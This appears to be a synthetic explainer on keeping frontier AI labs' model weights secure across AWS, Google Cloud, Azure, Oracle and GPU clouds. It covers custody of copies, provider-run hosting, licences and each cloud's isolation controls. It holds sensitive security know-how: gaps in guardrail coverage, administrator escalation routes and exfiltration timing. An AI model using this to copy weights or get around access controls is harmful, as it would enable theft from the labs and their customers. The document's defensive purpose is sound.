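# Protecting model weights when a frontier AI lab uses several cloud providers

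## Model weights, cloud accounts and the providers that labs rent from

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a user's text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by its weights to produce an answer. Nearly everything a lab gets for the money it spends on a training run is in the weights. The code for running the model is short by comparison, and much of it is public, so anyone with the weights and enough machines can run the model without the lab that trained it.

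Protecting model weights largely depends on cloud security, because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, rent most of their machines. The two labs that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By 2026 each had agreements with at least five cloud providers.

### Weights and checkpoints

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on the model's errors on a batch of text. A run can last for months, and on thousands of machines some hardware fails almost every day, so the training software regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage.

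A checkpoint from which training can resume holds more than the weights. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, usually keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent adjustments and one of their squares, and needs both to resume. Training software also tends to keep a "master" copy of the weights at four bytes each, because rounding at lower precision would erase tiny adjustments. A finished model can run without the averages or the master copy. Two bytes per weight are usually enough, and labs often use fewer.

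A thief needs only the weights to run the model or train it further for a new purpose. With a full checkpoint, a competent thief can also resume the lab's own training run from the point where the lab saved it.

A lab cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password. The weights run on any suitable machine without contacting the lab, and copying them takes only disk space. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies stayed in circulation. Theft also weakens a lab's safeguards. Some are filters that the lab runs around the model, so the thief does not get them, and a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals trained into the weights.

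A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and the thief needs accelerators (chips built for AI computation, most commonly Nvidia's GPUs) to use it. These limits reduce the harm but don't undo the theft, so an alarm that goes off after the transfer has finished can help protect only the next model.

### What training and serving each require

Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, connected by very fast links, working together for weeks or months. The training run reads large amounts of text and writes large checkpoints. Outside users don't need access to the run, but many researchers and engineers do, as do the automated programs that launch jobs and restart them after a failure.

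Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. It needs only the weights, but they must be loaded in the memory of running accelerators. Each set of machines can answer a limited number of people at a time, so a lab with millions of users loads the same weights into many groups of machines, often in several countries. These machines process text from strangers all day, and each group must be able to fetch and decrypt the weights whenever it starts up.

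Judging by spending, model weights live mainly outside the customer-facing service. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which worked from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. By the same measure, a security programme that covered only the public service would miss most of the machines.

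### Accounts, administrators and the split of duties

A cloud provider rents out machines, storage and networks that its customers control remotely. A customer's account holds its machines and stored files, the list of people and programs that have access, and the bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this an account, Google Cloud a project and Microsoft's Azure a subscription, while Oracle divides a customer's tenancy into compartments. A large customer keeps many accounts with each provider so that a mistake in a research account does not expose the one that serves the public.

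An administrator is an identity, either a person or a program, that can change anything in the account, including what everyone else may do there. Administrators work through the management interface, which consists of the web console and the programming interface behind it. Customers use it to create machines, copy disks and change permissions. Someone could therefore reach the weights either through the machine that holds them or through the management interface. With the right permissions, they could use the management interface to copy a disk, or share a storage area with an outside account, without ever logging in to a GPU server. Hardening the servers does not prevent this.

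Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement that Amazon and Microsoft both call shared responsibility. The provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware, the network, the conduct of its own staff, and the virtualisation software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer is responsible for its identities and permissions, its network rules, the programs it runs and, in most set-ups, the policy on its encryption keys. A lab is therefore at fault if it leaves a storage area open to the public, while the provider is at fault if a flaw in its virtualisation software lets one customer read another's memory.

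The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the product. A customer that rents a virtual machine maintains the operating system. With a managed service, the provider runs the software and the customer only sends requests, so the provider does more of the work. On bare-metal servers, which GPU clouds often rent out whole, the customer controls nearly everything from the operating system up.

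A lab can directly inspect the security measures it is responsible for, but for those its cloud provider handles, it depends on contracts, auditors' certificates and, in a few cases, technical proof. Providers divide these responsibilities differently and describe them in different terms, so a lab with five providers has five arrangements to track, and a task could be left undone. For example, an engineer who knows that AWS handles something by default may assume that a GPU cloud does too.

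### Who rents from whom

Anthropic began with two suppliers, Amazon and Google. In 2023 they agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, which then spent much of the money on their clouds, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon is still its main supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (Anthropic, 2026), and Amazon gave the same figures. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. By then Anthropic was using over one million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own accelerators, to train and serve Claude.

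In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, accelerators designed by Google, and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's Azure computing capacity, which runs on Nvidia hardware. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) signed with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several more gigawatts from 2027.

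Labs then turned to GPU clouds, providers that mainly rent out accelerators. CoreWeave (2026), the best known of them, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic on 10 April to support the development and deployment of Claude, with capacity arriving from later that year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that the contract was worth several billion dollars and that the machines were in the United States. CoreWeave also claimed in its marketing that nine of the ten leading AI model providers use its platform. It did not list the ten, but if the claim is even roughly right, a serious breach at one GPU cloud could reach the models of several competing labs.

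Anthropic's most surprising provider is SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab and a direct competitor. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes an agreement to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same number of GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, refers to capacity across both Colossus and Colossus II, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and says either party can leave on 90 days' notice. That clause matters for protecting the weights because a lab that receives notice has three months to move its work and make sure no copy remains on machines that a rival owns.

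Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to The Indian Express. At $1.25 billion a month, three years of the May contracts with SpaceX would come to only about $45 billion, so most of the SpaceX figure must come from later agreements. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* mentions a series of SpaceX agreements between May and October 2026.

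Labs have also begun renting from smaller providers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal in August with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week before. A company that new has no operating record for a customer's security team to examine.

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to run all training and serving on Azure, according to Becher's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* (2025), which also lists the deals that followed. Technology Magazine's *CoreWeave Becomes the Backbone for Leading AI Developers* breaks down the CoreWeave contracts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's models are now available everywhere* covers the larger AWS commitment of 2026.

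| Provider | OpenAI's reported commitment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | $250 billion of purchases, in a 2025 restructuring that ended Azure's exclusivity | Becher |
| Oracle | $300 billion over five years | Becher |
| CoreWeave | $11.9 billion (March 2025), $4 billion (May) and $6.5 billion (September) | Technology Magazine |
| Google Cloud | Capacity for ChatGPT from June 2025, terms undisclosed | Becher |
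| AWS | $38 billion over seven years (late 2025) | Becher |
| AWS | $100 billion over eight years, including Trainium chips (February 2026) | The Next Web |

These are purchase commitments, many of them for data centres that do not exist yet. They show where a lab's weights are likely to go over the coming years, but give little indication of how many copies are stored in each place today.

### Why labs spread themselves across providers

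Labs rent from several providers mainly because computing capacity is scarce. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80 times a year in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for ten. OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had "run out of GPUs", as its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it. GPU clouds and former cryptocurrency miners already have land and power, so they can deliver capacity sooner than the largest cloud providers, which have backlogs. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic at first wanted much larger sites but has become open to data centres as small as 50 megawatts. Splitting the same total capacity among smaller sites means more buildings and more operators' staff, and probably more places that hold the weights.

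Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, and has said that one reason is to match workloads to the best-suited chip. Amazon makes Trainium and Google makes TPUs, so choosing a chip has mostly meant choosing a provider too. UA.News describes a coordination layer that Anthropic built to distribute work across all these chips. Such a layer is a security risk because software that can start jobs on every provider needs an identity that every provider accepts, and anyone who takes control of the software gains the same access.

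Labs also sell their models through cloud providers, because business customers like to buy a model within their existing account, using the same billing and access rules. Anthropic offers Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and says that more than 100,000 customers use it through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's models reached AWS customers in 2026, one day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell them. Each of these channels puts a working copy of the model on the provider's machines, though who operates those machines varies by channel.

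Finally, the suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and the prospect of $20 billion more. Microsoft and Nvidia committed up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively alongside the Azure deal, and Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI in the same month that OpenAI committed its $100 billion to AWS. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A lab that came to distrust the security of one of these companies would find it very hard to leave. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and UA.News reports that it wants to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors. Outside partners would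 still supply the buildings and power and operate the sites.

Resilience is another reason often given for using several cloud providers. Becher points out that OpenAI can reroute work when one provider fails. Rerouting works only if the weights are already at the other provider or can be copied there quickly, so this kind of resilience requires extra copies of the weights.

### Three meanings of "multi-cloud"

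People use the word "multi-cloud" for three arrangements that expose the weights in quite different ways.

A lab may train its main model with one provider and use another for smaller experiments or for serving. Weights then move between providers at particular moments, such as when a model is finished, so the lab can plan and monitor each transfer.

When a lab serves the same model on several clouds, each provider holds the complete weights for as long as the model is on sale there, and the lab has to send every new version to all of them. An attacker therefore needs to breach only one provider to steal the weights.

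When one training run spans several clouds, machines at different providers train the same model and exchange updates throughout. Heavy traffic between the providers is therefore normal for weeks, which makes theft of the weights harder to spot. Each provider may also have a full checkpoint on its machines.

Anthropic serves the same model on several clouds. It also says it trains and runs Claude on several kinds of chip, which is consistent with running different jobs on different clouds. None of the announcements above describes a single training run split between providers. The closest example is Project Rainier, a training cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic across several US data centres, but Amazon operates all of them.

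### The example lab

Labs do not publish where their weights are, so every calculation from here on uses an invented lab, called the example lab, which rents from five providers. It trains mainly on AWS, sends overflow training jobs to Oracle, and serves the same model on AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave. Each training run stays on one provider.

The example lab's model has 1 trillion parameters (learned numbers), a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate of any real model. At two bytes each, the weights for serving take up 2 terabytes (TB). A full training checkpoint stores a four-byte master weight and two four-byte optimiser values for every parameter, which is 12 bytes per parameter, or about 12 TB in total.

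The example lab's 2 TB model size also gives an idea of the hardware a thief would need to run it. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a design from 2022, has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The model would not quite fit on three of these servers, but it would fit on four with room for each request's working data. Four servers would run it slowly for a handful of users, which is enough for many purposes.

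## Who operates the machines and accounts that hold a model

The example lab stores the same 2 TB of weights on AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave, but different people can access each copy. Custody means who operates the account, software, keys and hardware that hold a given copy. It can differ between copies of the same model, so a lab may have to track several kinds of custody, sometimes two at the same provider.

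Four questions settle who has custody of a copy:

1. Who administers the account? Administrators decide which people and programs may read the file, and whether the account keeps a log of reads.
2. Who runs the serving software? It loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, so anyone who can log in to its machines or release a new version of it can probably reach the live copy.
3. Who controls the decryption key? Clouds generally encrypt stored files, and a program that loads the weights must first get a key service to unlock them. Whoever writes the key's policy can refuse. A refusal stops new machines from loading the weights but has no effect on a live copy.
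4. Who has the hardware? The company that runs the data centre can physically reach the machines, and it usually controls the lowest layer of software on them as well.

A lab normally owns the legal rights to its model wherever the copies are, and a licence is its permission for someone else to use the model. Neither ownership nor a licence determines who can read the weights. A GPU cloud may have a lab's weights in its servers' memory with no right to use them, while a licensee may have rights to a model it has not yet received. Someone who steals decrypted weights has no ownership or licence, but has complete custody of the stolen copy.

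### The lab's own account on rented machines

A lab that rents servers and runs its own software on them, as is normal for training, has about as much control as a cloud customer can get. Under the shared responsibility model, the provider is normally responsible for only the hardware and the software layer directly above it.

The provider's design of that layer determines what its staff can do from it. AWS says that nobody can log in to the hosts of its Nitro System, the platform beneath its virtual machines, or read a customer's memory. Staff who maintain a host have only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of them exposes customer data. AWS accepts that, as a result, its engineers cannot debug a host in place when a rare fault needs closer inspection, and must work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate hardware. This is AWS's account of its own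 design, and a lab cannot assume that it holds for another provider's machines.

If it does hold, the people who can most easily read the weights are the lab's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with very sensitive data consider shutting these people out too, by starting machines from a system image that can prove which software it contains and gives operators no way in. This separates the power to run an account from the power to read what is in it, but an administrator who can rewrite the key policy can still allow a different, less restricted machine to decrypt the weights.

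### Models that the provider runs

AWS makes most of these decisions on Amazon Bedrock, its service through which businesses use models from many labs. In each AWS Region (a geographic cluster of data centres) where Bedrock operates, it has one Model Deployment Account for each company that supplies models, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic's models should therefore be in a different account from another lab's. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the labs have no access to them.

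AWS says that after a lab delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy of a model provider's inference and training software" in these accounts. The phrase doesn't mention the weights, but the accounts must also hold them, because the software cannot answer a prompt without them. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a post about the engine that runs Bedrock's models, also refers to services that handle model weights. In programming, a deep copy is a full duplicate that does not depend on the original. If AWS means it in that sense, a lab that deletes its original, or withdraws the key to it, does not affect the copy in Bedrock. The training software is probably there because Bedrock's customers can fine-tune some models by training them further on their own data.

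AWS presents the labs' lack of access as protection for customers. A lab that cannot enter the accounts cannot see Bedrock's logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and banks will want this privacy, but the lab's security team also cannot see any record of who accessed the weights.

According to the Mantle post, AWS operators cannot sign in to the machines that run the Mantle engine because AWS did not install the usual remote-login tools. New inference software needs a valid signature before it can run, and services that handle weights must produce cryptographic evidence of the software they started with. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, this design applies to every Bedrock model.

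However, the promise is about customer data, which AWS illustrates with prompts and completions. If nobody can sign in to a machine, the weights in its memory are probably protected too. The post gives no comparable account of the stored file that the machines load the weights from, or of the people who can change permissions on it. A thief would find the stored file a more convenient target because it is complete and in one place.

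Google sells other companies' models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. It offers these "partner models" as a managed service, so customers send requests to Google's endpoints and don't manage any machines. The catalogue includes Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse models and, in preview, OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

Google says that it does not share prompts or responses with third parties, including when customers use partner models. A lab that operated the serving machines would handle the prompts, so Google most likely operates them itself. This inference is weaker evidence than AWS's explicit statement about Bedrock. Google does not say which account holds a partner's weights, who controls the key, or whether the partner receives any log of access to the weights.

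### Models that the lab runs inside the provider's cloud

Microsoft offers Claude on different terms through its model catalogue, Microsoft Foundry. During the preview, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure supplied only billing and access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. At the end of June 2026 the companies added a version that runs on Azure. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that in this version Azure infrastructure receives the request, runs the API and does the computation on the GPUs. However, Anthropic still runs the inference and is the data processor, the party that handles customers' data, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

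The older version remains on sale. Anthropic says it operates both versions, one on Azure infrastructure and the other on its own. Because Anthropic rents most of its machines, "its own" tells us who runs the software but not whose building the accelerators are in. A request that a customer makes through Microsoft may well be processed in a Microsoft competitor's data centre.

The Azure-hosted version has only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic's Fable models and its Mythos models, which it offers to a limited group, run only in the Anthropic-hosted version. There is little evidence that Anthropic did this for security, to keep its most sensitive weights off Microsoft's machines. Anthropic has said that it wants both versions to offer the same models eventually, and Google's catalogue already includes Fable, so Anthropic is evidently willing to place Fable's weights with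 at least one large provider.

Running the service also lets Anthropic see customer activity on Azure that it can't see on Bedrock. Content that its safety systems flag stays on Azure infrastructure, where Anthropic can review it, while usage records, identifiers and safety scores go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Logs of customer requests don't record reads of the weight file, but the same team probably sees the machines that produce both kinds of log.

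Some customers dislike this arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* collected reactions from European companies. One consultant's client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry, and one commenter finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them. A handful of LinkedIn and Reddit posts is poor evidence about the whole market, but it is plausible that a customer that already trusts its cloud provider would rather not have a second company handle its data. Each time a lab makes a sale by letting the provider run the model, custody of a copy moves from the lab to the provider.

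Marketing terms don't reliably show who operates the machines and accounts that hold a model. Anthropic's announcement describes Claude as running "in your Azure environment", although Anthropic operates it. InfoQ quotes Anthropic documentation that places inference on Bedrock and Vertex AI in the customer's "cloud tenant", which, taken literally, does not fit AWS's description of accounts that belong to the Bedrock team. The term "partner model" is also ambiguous. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* covers other companies' models that Microsoft hosts and manages, and also models whose weights go onto dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. A lab that wants to keep its weights secret would have to avoid the second option, because it gives every buyer custody of the weights.

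### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has lasting rights to OpenAI's technology, while Amazon and Google are not known to have similar rights to Anthropic's. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to what the agreement calls research were due to end in 2030 or once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

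"Research" covers OpenAI's confidential methods and models that it intends only for internal use. It otherwise excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for inference and fine-tuning, and Microsoft retains its rights to these. On the most natural reading, Microsoft's rights to the weights of a model that OpenAI sells last through 2032, while its rights to a model that OpenAI uses only in-house could end sooner. The full contract may define this differently.

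Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement on 27 April 2026, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), which also summarises the older terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. The short public version of the amendment does not name weights or cover the research rights, so it is not publicly known how much of the 2025 wording still applies.

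Microsoft has working copies of OpenAI's models, which a licence alone would not provide. Microsoft says that it hosts the models in its own Azure environment and that they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and Microsoft employees review the samples that Microsoft's automated systems flag as possible abuse. Claude and GPT models can therefore appear in the same Foundry catalogue even though Anthropic operates Claude and Microsoft operates the GPT models.

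The end of exclusivity let other companies hold copies of OpenAI's frontier models in addition to those on Azure. Until then, the main obstacle to selling the models on Bedrock was a contract, and Microsoft had considered suing over the planned AWS products, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. On 28 April, GPT-5.4 went on sale in Bedrock as a limited preview, with GPT-5.5 to follow within weeks. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* later listed the latest GPT and Claude models on the same engine. AWS mentions no exception to its rule about Model Deployment Accounts, so there is presumably one for OpenAI in each Region where Bedrock offers its models, and OpenAI presumably cannot log in to it either.

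The table gives the answers to the four questions for each of these arrangements. Answers marked "probably" are inferred from how the companies describe the service.

| Arrangement | Administers the account | Runs the serving software | Controls the decryption key | Has the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own account on rented machines | Lab | Lab | Lab, in most set-ups | Provider |
| Claude and GPT models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Not public | AWS |
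| Partner models on Google Cloud | Not public, probably Google | Probably Google | Not public | Google |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Not public, probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not public | Microsoft |

The key column is nearly empty because the providers write their public documentation for people who buy access to a model, and those buyers have little reason to ask who can unlock the lab's weights. Microsoft, for example, explains which keys encrypt customers' uploaded files and whether customers can supply their own. A lab could still negotiate control of the key in a private contract, which would change how to read a whole row of the table. If AWS had to request the key from a service that Anthropic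 controls each time a Bedrock machine loaded Claude, Anthropic would have a log of every load and could refuse the next one. No public source shows that such an arrangement exists.

### A read that the lab cannot see

Suppose the example lab sells its model through Bedrock and also serves it from its own AWS account. An identity with valid permissions then reads the whole 2 TB weight file and sends it to a new destination.

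If someone reads the weights without authorization in the lab's own account, the lab has a good chance of finding out. The read appears in the lab's logs if someone has turned on logging of individual file reads, which AWS's activity log leaves off by default. The lab's security team can then remove the identity's permissions or disable the key without asking anyone. But if a provider insider could copy the memory or disk from beneath the lab's software, the copy would not appear in the lab's logs, and the lab would depend on the provider's records.

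If the same read happens in the Bedrock account, the lab's logs don't record it. Usage and revenue reports show nothing unusual either, because reading a file involves no customer request. AWS says that it logs access to systems that store or process customer data, monitors that access for anomalies and audits it. An AWS analyst might notice the read if this monitoring also covers the stored weights, but AWS does not explicitly say whether it does. Only AWS can revoke the access of the identity that read the file. The lab can stop selling the model on Bedrock and stop delivering new versions, but the copy in the account remains until AWS deletes it.

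How quickly AWS tells the lab about an alarm also matters. At 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to transfer. If an AWS analyst spends half an hour investigating before phoning the lab, the copy is complete before the lab learns of the alarm.

For Claude hosted on Azure, the access records are probably split between Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic would see reads made through the software it operates, and Microsoft would see what its own staff did to the hosts, so an investigator would need both logs. For OpenAI's models in Foundry, Microsoft controls both the log and the ability to shut the models off, and a security failure does not end its right to have the model. OpenAI could press Microsoft to fix the flaw, but the published terms give OpenAI no obvious way to make Microsoft delete the weights.

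Some labs can still refuse customers on a provider's platform. While Claude Mythos Preview was in Foundry, for example, Microsoft noted that Anthropic alone decided who could use it. This controls who may send prompts to the model, but it doesn't restrict anyone who can read the file of weights.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company might interfere with Claude after the military had deployed it. At a court hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's side told the judge that the company cannot alter or access Claude once it is on government systems. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer did not dispute this and conceded that there was no evidence Anthropic could update the model there without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way. In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that after deployment it has no visibility,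 no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reported that the filing concerned classified military networks.

Anthropic had a legal interest in saying it had no control, so its word alone would not settle the point. The government's concession makes the claim considerably more credible, because the government's case depended on Anthropic keeping some control. The legal dispute was about sabotage by the lab, but the same facts apply to theft from the customer. If somebody copied Claude's weights off one of those networks, Anthropic would have no log to check and no system it could shut down, and it would probably find out only if the Pentagon told it.

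## How AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle Cloud separate environments

A lab has the most control over its weights in the accounts it runs itself. There, it decides who can read them by using the provider's isolation controls, which keep one environment from reaching another. AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle Cloud have broadly similar controls, so an engineer who knows one cloud can often guess how another works, but some wrong guesses would expose a weight file.

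Cloud providers separate environments with four layers of controls. Containers, such as AWS accounts, separate one set of machines and files from another. Guardrails are rules that a lab sets above an account and that the account's administrators cannot remove. Permissions determine who can read a storage bucket, the named store of files where a lab would normally keep its weights. Network conditions restrict where read requests can come from, so a thief can't use a stolen credential from their own computer.

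### Containers and the administrators above them

The strongest boundary between environments on AWS is the account. A program in one account can't read another account's files unless both accounts permit it. Large customers group their accounts into an organisation and run it from one management account. When a lab creates an account from the organisation's console, AWS automatically adds a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily) that lets the management account's users take full administrative control of the new account. An account that joins by invitation doesn't get this role automatically, according to AWS's *Creating OrganizationAccountAccessRole for an invited account with Amazon Organizations*. The example lab could easily have both kinds of account, so it should check which ones the central team can enter.

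Google Cloud customers arrange projects in folders under an organisation, and each project inherits the access granted at the levels above it. If an administrator gives someone read access to storage at the organisation level, that person can read the buckets in every project below, as Google Cloud explains. The grant does not appear in the project's own policy, and the project's administrators can't remove it. To find out who can read the weight store, a lab has to check the policies on the bucket, the project, every folder above it and the organisation.

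Azure separates the two jobs that Google's inheritance combines. A customer's staff and programs have identities in a directory called a tenant, while its machines and files are in subscriptions. The directory's most powerful administrator, the Global Administrator, may have no access to the subscriptions, according to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*. But a Global Administrator can change one setting to gain the right to assign roles in every subscription linked to the directory, and could then assign themselves a role that allows them to read the weights. At many companies the same directory also controls staff email, so a lab's office IT administrator could gain access to the weights in these two steps.

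An Oracle compartment is closer to a folder than to an AWS account. Every Oracle tenancy starts with a group called Administrators, whose members can manage everything in every compartment without first changing a setting or taking on a role. A lab that wants an Oracle container as separate as an AWS account needs a second tenancy.

A mistake about any of these containers would matter most in a small company, where one person often holds the top role on several clouds. On Oracle, that person can read the weights directly. On AWS and Azure, they must usually first take a visible step that a security team can set an alarm on. On Google, whether they can read the weights directly depends on the roles they were given at the top level.

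### Guardrails

One of AWS's two main types of guardrail, the service control policy, limits what the identities in an account can do, whatever permissions the account's administrators grant. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the limit applies even to the root user, the login that comes with each account and otherwise has full access to it. The policy covers only the organisation's own identities, so it doesn't stop an outsider from reading a bucket that an administrator has opened to them.

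AWS (2024) filled this gap with resource control policies, which limit access to the files and keys themselves, regardless of who makes the request. They covered five services at launch, including the storage service S3 and the key service. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* later reached 25 services. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, from the security vendor Native, counted 44 by August 2026, but Bedrock was still missing. A policy that protects a bucket therefore doesn't protect a copy of the weights that someone loads into Bedrock.

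AWS makes several exceptions that affect where a lab should keep its weights:

- Neither type of policy applies to the management account, so the weight store should never be there.
- Neither type restricts service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for the customer.
- Resource control policies don't cover encryption keys that AWS manages on the customer's behalf. A lab that wants a guardrail on the key has to create its own.
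- The policies apply only to accounts in the organisation. A lab should therefore stop its account administrators from taking an account out of it, which a service control policy can do.

Google uses "organisation policy" for rules about configuration, such as a ban on sharing resources with people outside the company. AWS uses the same phrase for service and resource control policies, which limit who can do what. Google's closer equivalent to those is a deny policy. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, an administrator attaches it to an organisation, folder or project, lists the people and programs it affects, and names any exceptions. Google checks deny policies before any grants, so a project owner can't override one set at a higher level.

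Google's deny policies are less flexible than AWS's. Customers can deny only the permissions on a published list, and the conditions can refer only to tags, the labels that customers put on their resources. A lab can't use a deny policy to block reads from outside its private network, although Google has a separate control for that.

Azure Policy mostly governs how resources are configured. A lab can set a rule on a management group, which contains subscriptions, and Azure will refuse to create any storage account that breaks it. Subscription administrators can't remove the rule. But Azure Policy doesn't check each attempt to read a file, so it can't block a read by someone who has permission.

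Azure also has deny assignments, which block named actions even for people whose roles permit them. In December 2025, customers still could not create them directly. They can get one through a deployment stack, a group of resources that Azure manages together, with settings that protect those resources from unwanted changes. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* describes two roles that separate the people who manage a stack from those who can change its deny settings, but Microsoft was still introducing the permission check behind this separation, region by region. A lab could use a stack to stop people from altering its weight store, but not to limit read access to a single program.

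Oracle's security zones work much like Azure Policy. A lab attaches a set of rules to a compartment, and Oracle refuses operations that break them, such as making a bucket public. Oracle's access policies used to contain only "allow" statements, but Oracle has since added deny statements, which a lab has to switch on for its tenancy. A lab that uses them should check whether they apply to the Administrators group.

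The names for these environments are still changing. AWS is releasing a new experience to a limited number of customers in which they work in "projects" and AWS manages the service and resource control policies. Saying that a model is "in its own project" therefore no longer makes clear which cloud it is in or who writes the guardrails.

### Permission to read a bucket

On AWS, an administrator can allow an identity to read from a bucket through a policy attached to either the identity or the bucket. For most resources, either policy is enough when the identity and the resource are in the same account, according to AWS (2025). An auditor who checks only the policies attached to identities can therefore miss people who have access through the bucket's policy.

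AWS treats encryption keys more strictly, because a key's policy must explicitly allow access. If the example lab keeps the key in a different account with different administrators, an outsider added to the bucket policy by mistake still can't read the 2 TB of data.

According to Google Cloud, a person who can update a bucket's ordinary settings can't change its access policy or its IP filter (a list of network addresses allowed to reach it) without the specific permissions for those. A lab can therefore let its storage engineers do routine work without letting them add readers. It should also turn on uniform bucket-level access, which stops people from setting separate permissions on individual files.

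Azure separates permission to manage a storage account from permission to read its contents, but this protects files less than it appears to. An Azure storage account holds files, and a customer can have many in one subscription, so it is much smaller than an AWS account. The Owner role grants full control of a subscription but doesn't include permission to read the files. However, an Owner can normally fetch the storage account's keys, which open everything in it, or give themselves a role that does include reading. A lab can turn the keys off and use Azure Policy to keep them off.

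Oracle administrators write permissions as statements close to English, such as "Allow group Serving to read objects in compartment Weights". Each statement is easy to review on its own, but Oracle adds them all together, so a narrow statement doesn't cancel an older, broad one. Oracle also supports pre-authenticated requests, which are links that let anyone who has them read a file without signing in. AWS and Azure have similar signed links. A lab has to control who can create these links as carefully as it controls who can read the weights.

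### Reads from a private network

Cloud storage normally has a public address, so anyone with a valid credential can read a bucket from anywhere. To prevent this, a lab can require requests to come from its virtual private network, an isolated network it defines inside the cloud.

On AWS, machines in such a network can reach storage through a VPC endpoint, a private connection that doesn't cross the internet. A lab previously had to list every permitted network or endpoint in its policies and update the list each time someone added one. AWS (2025) introduced conditions that refer to the account, group of accounts or organisation that owns the endpoint, so a policy can admit the whole organisation's networks in one line. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* warns that using these conditions with a service that doesn't support them can give unintended results. The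 customer assembles a "data perimeter" on AWS from several kinds of policy, so there is no single setting to check.

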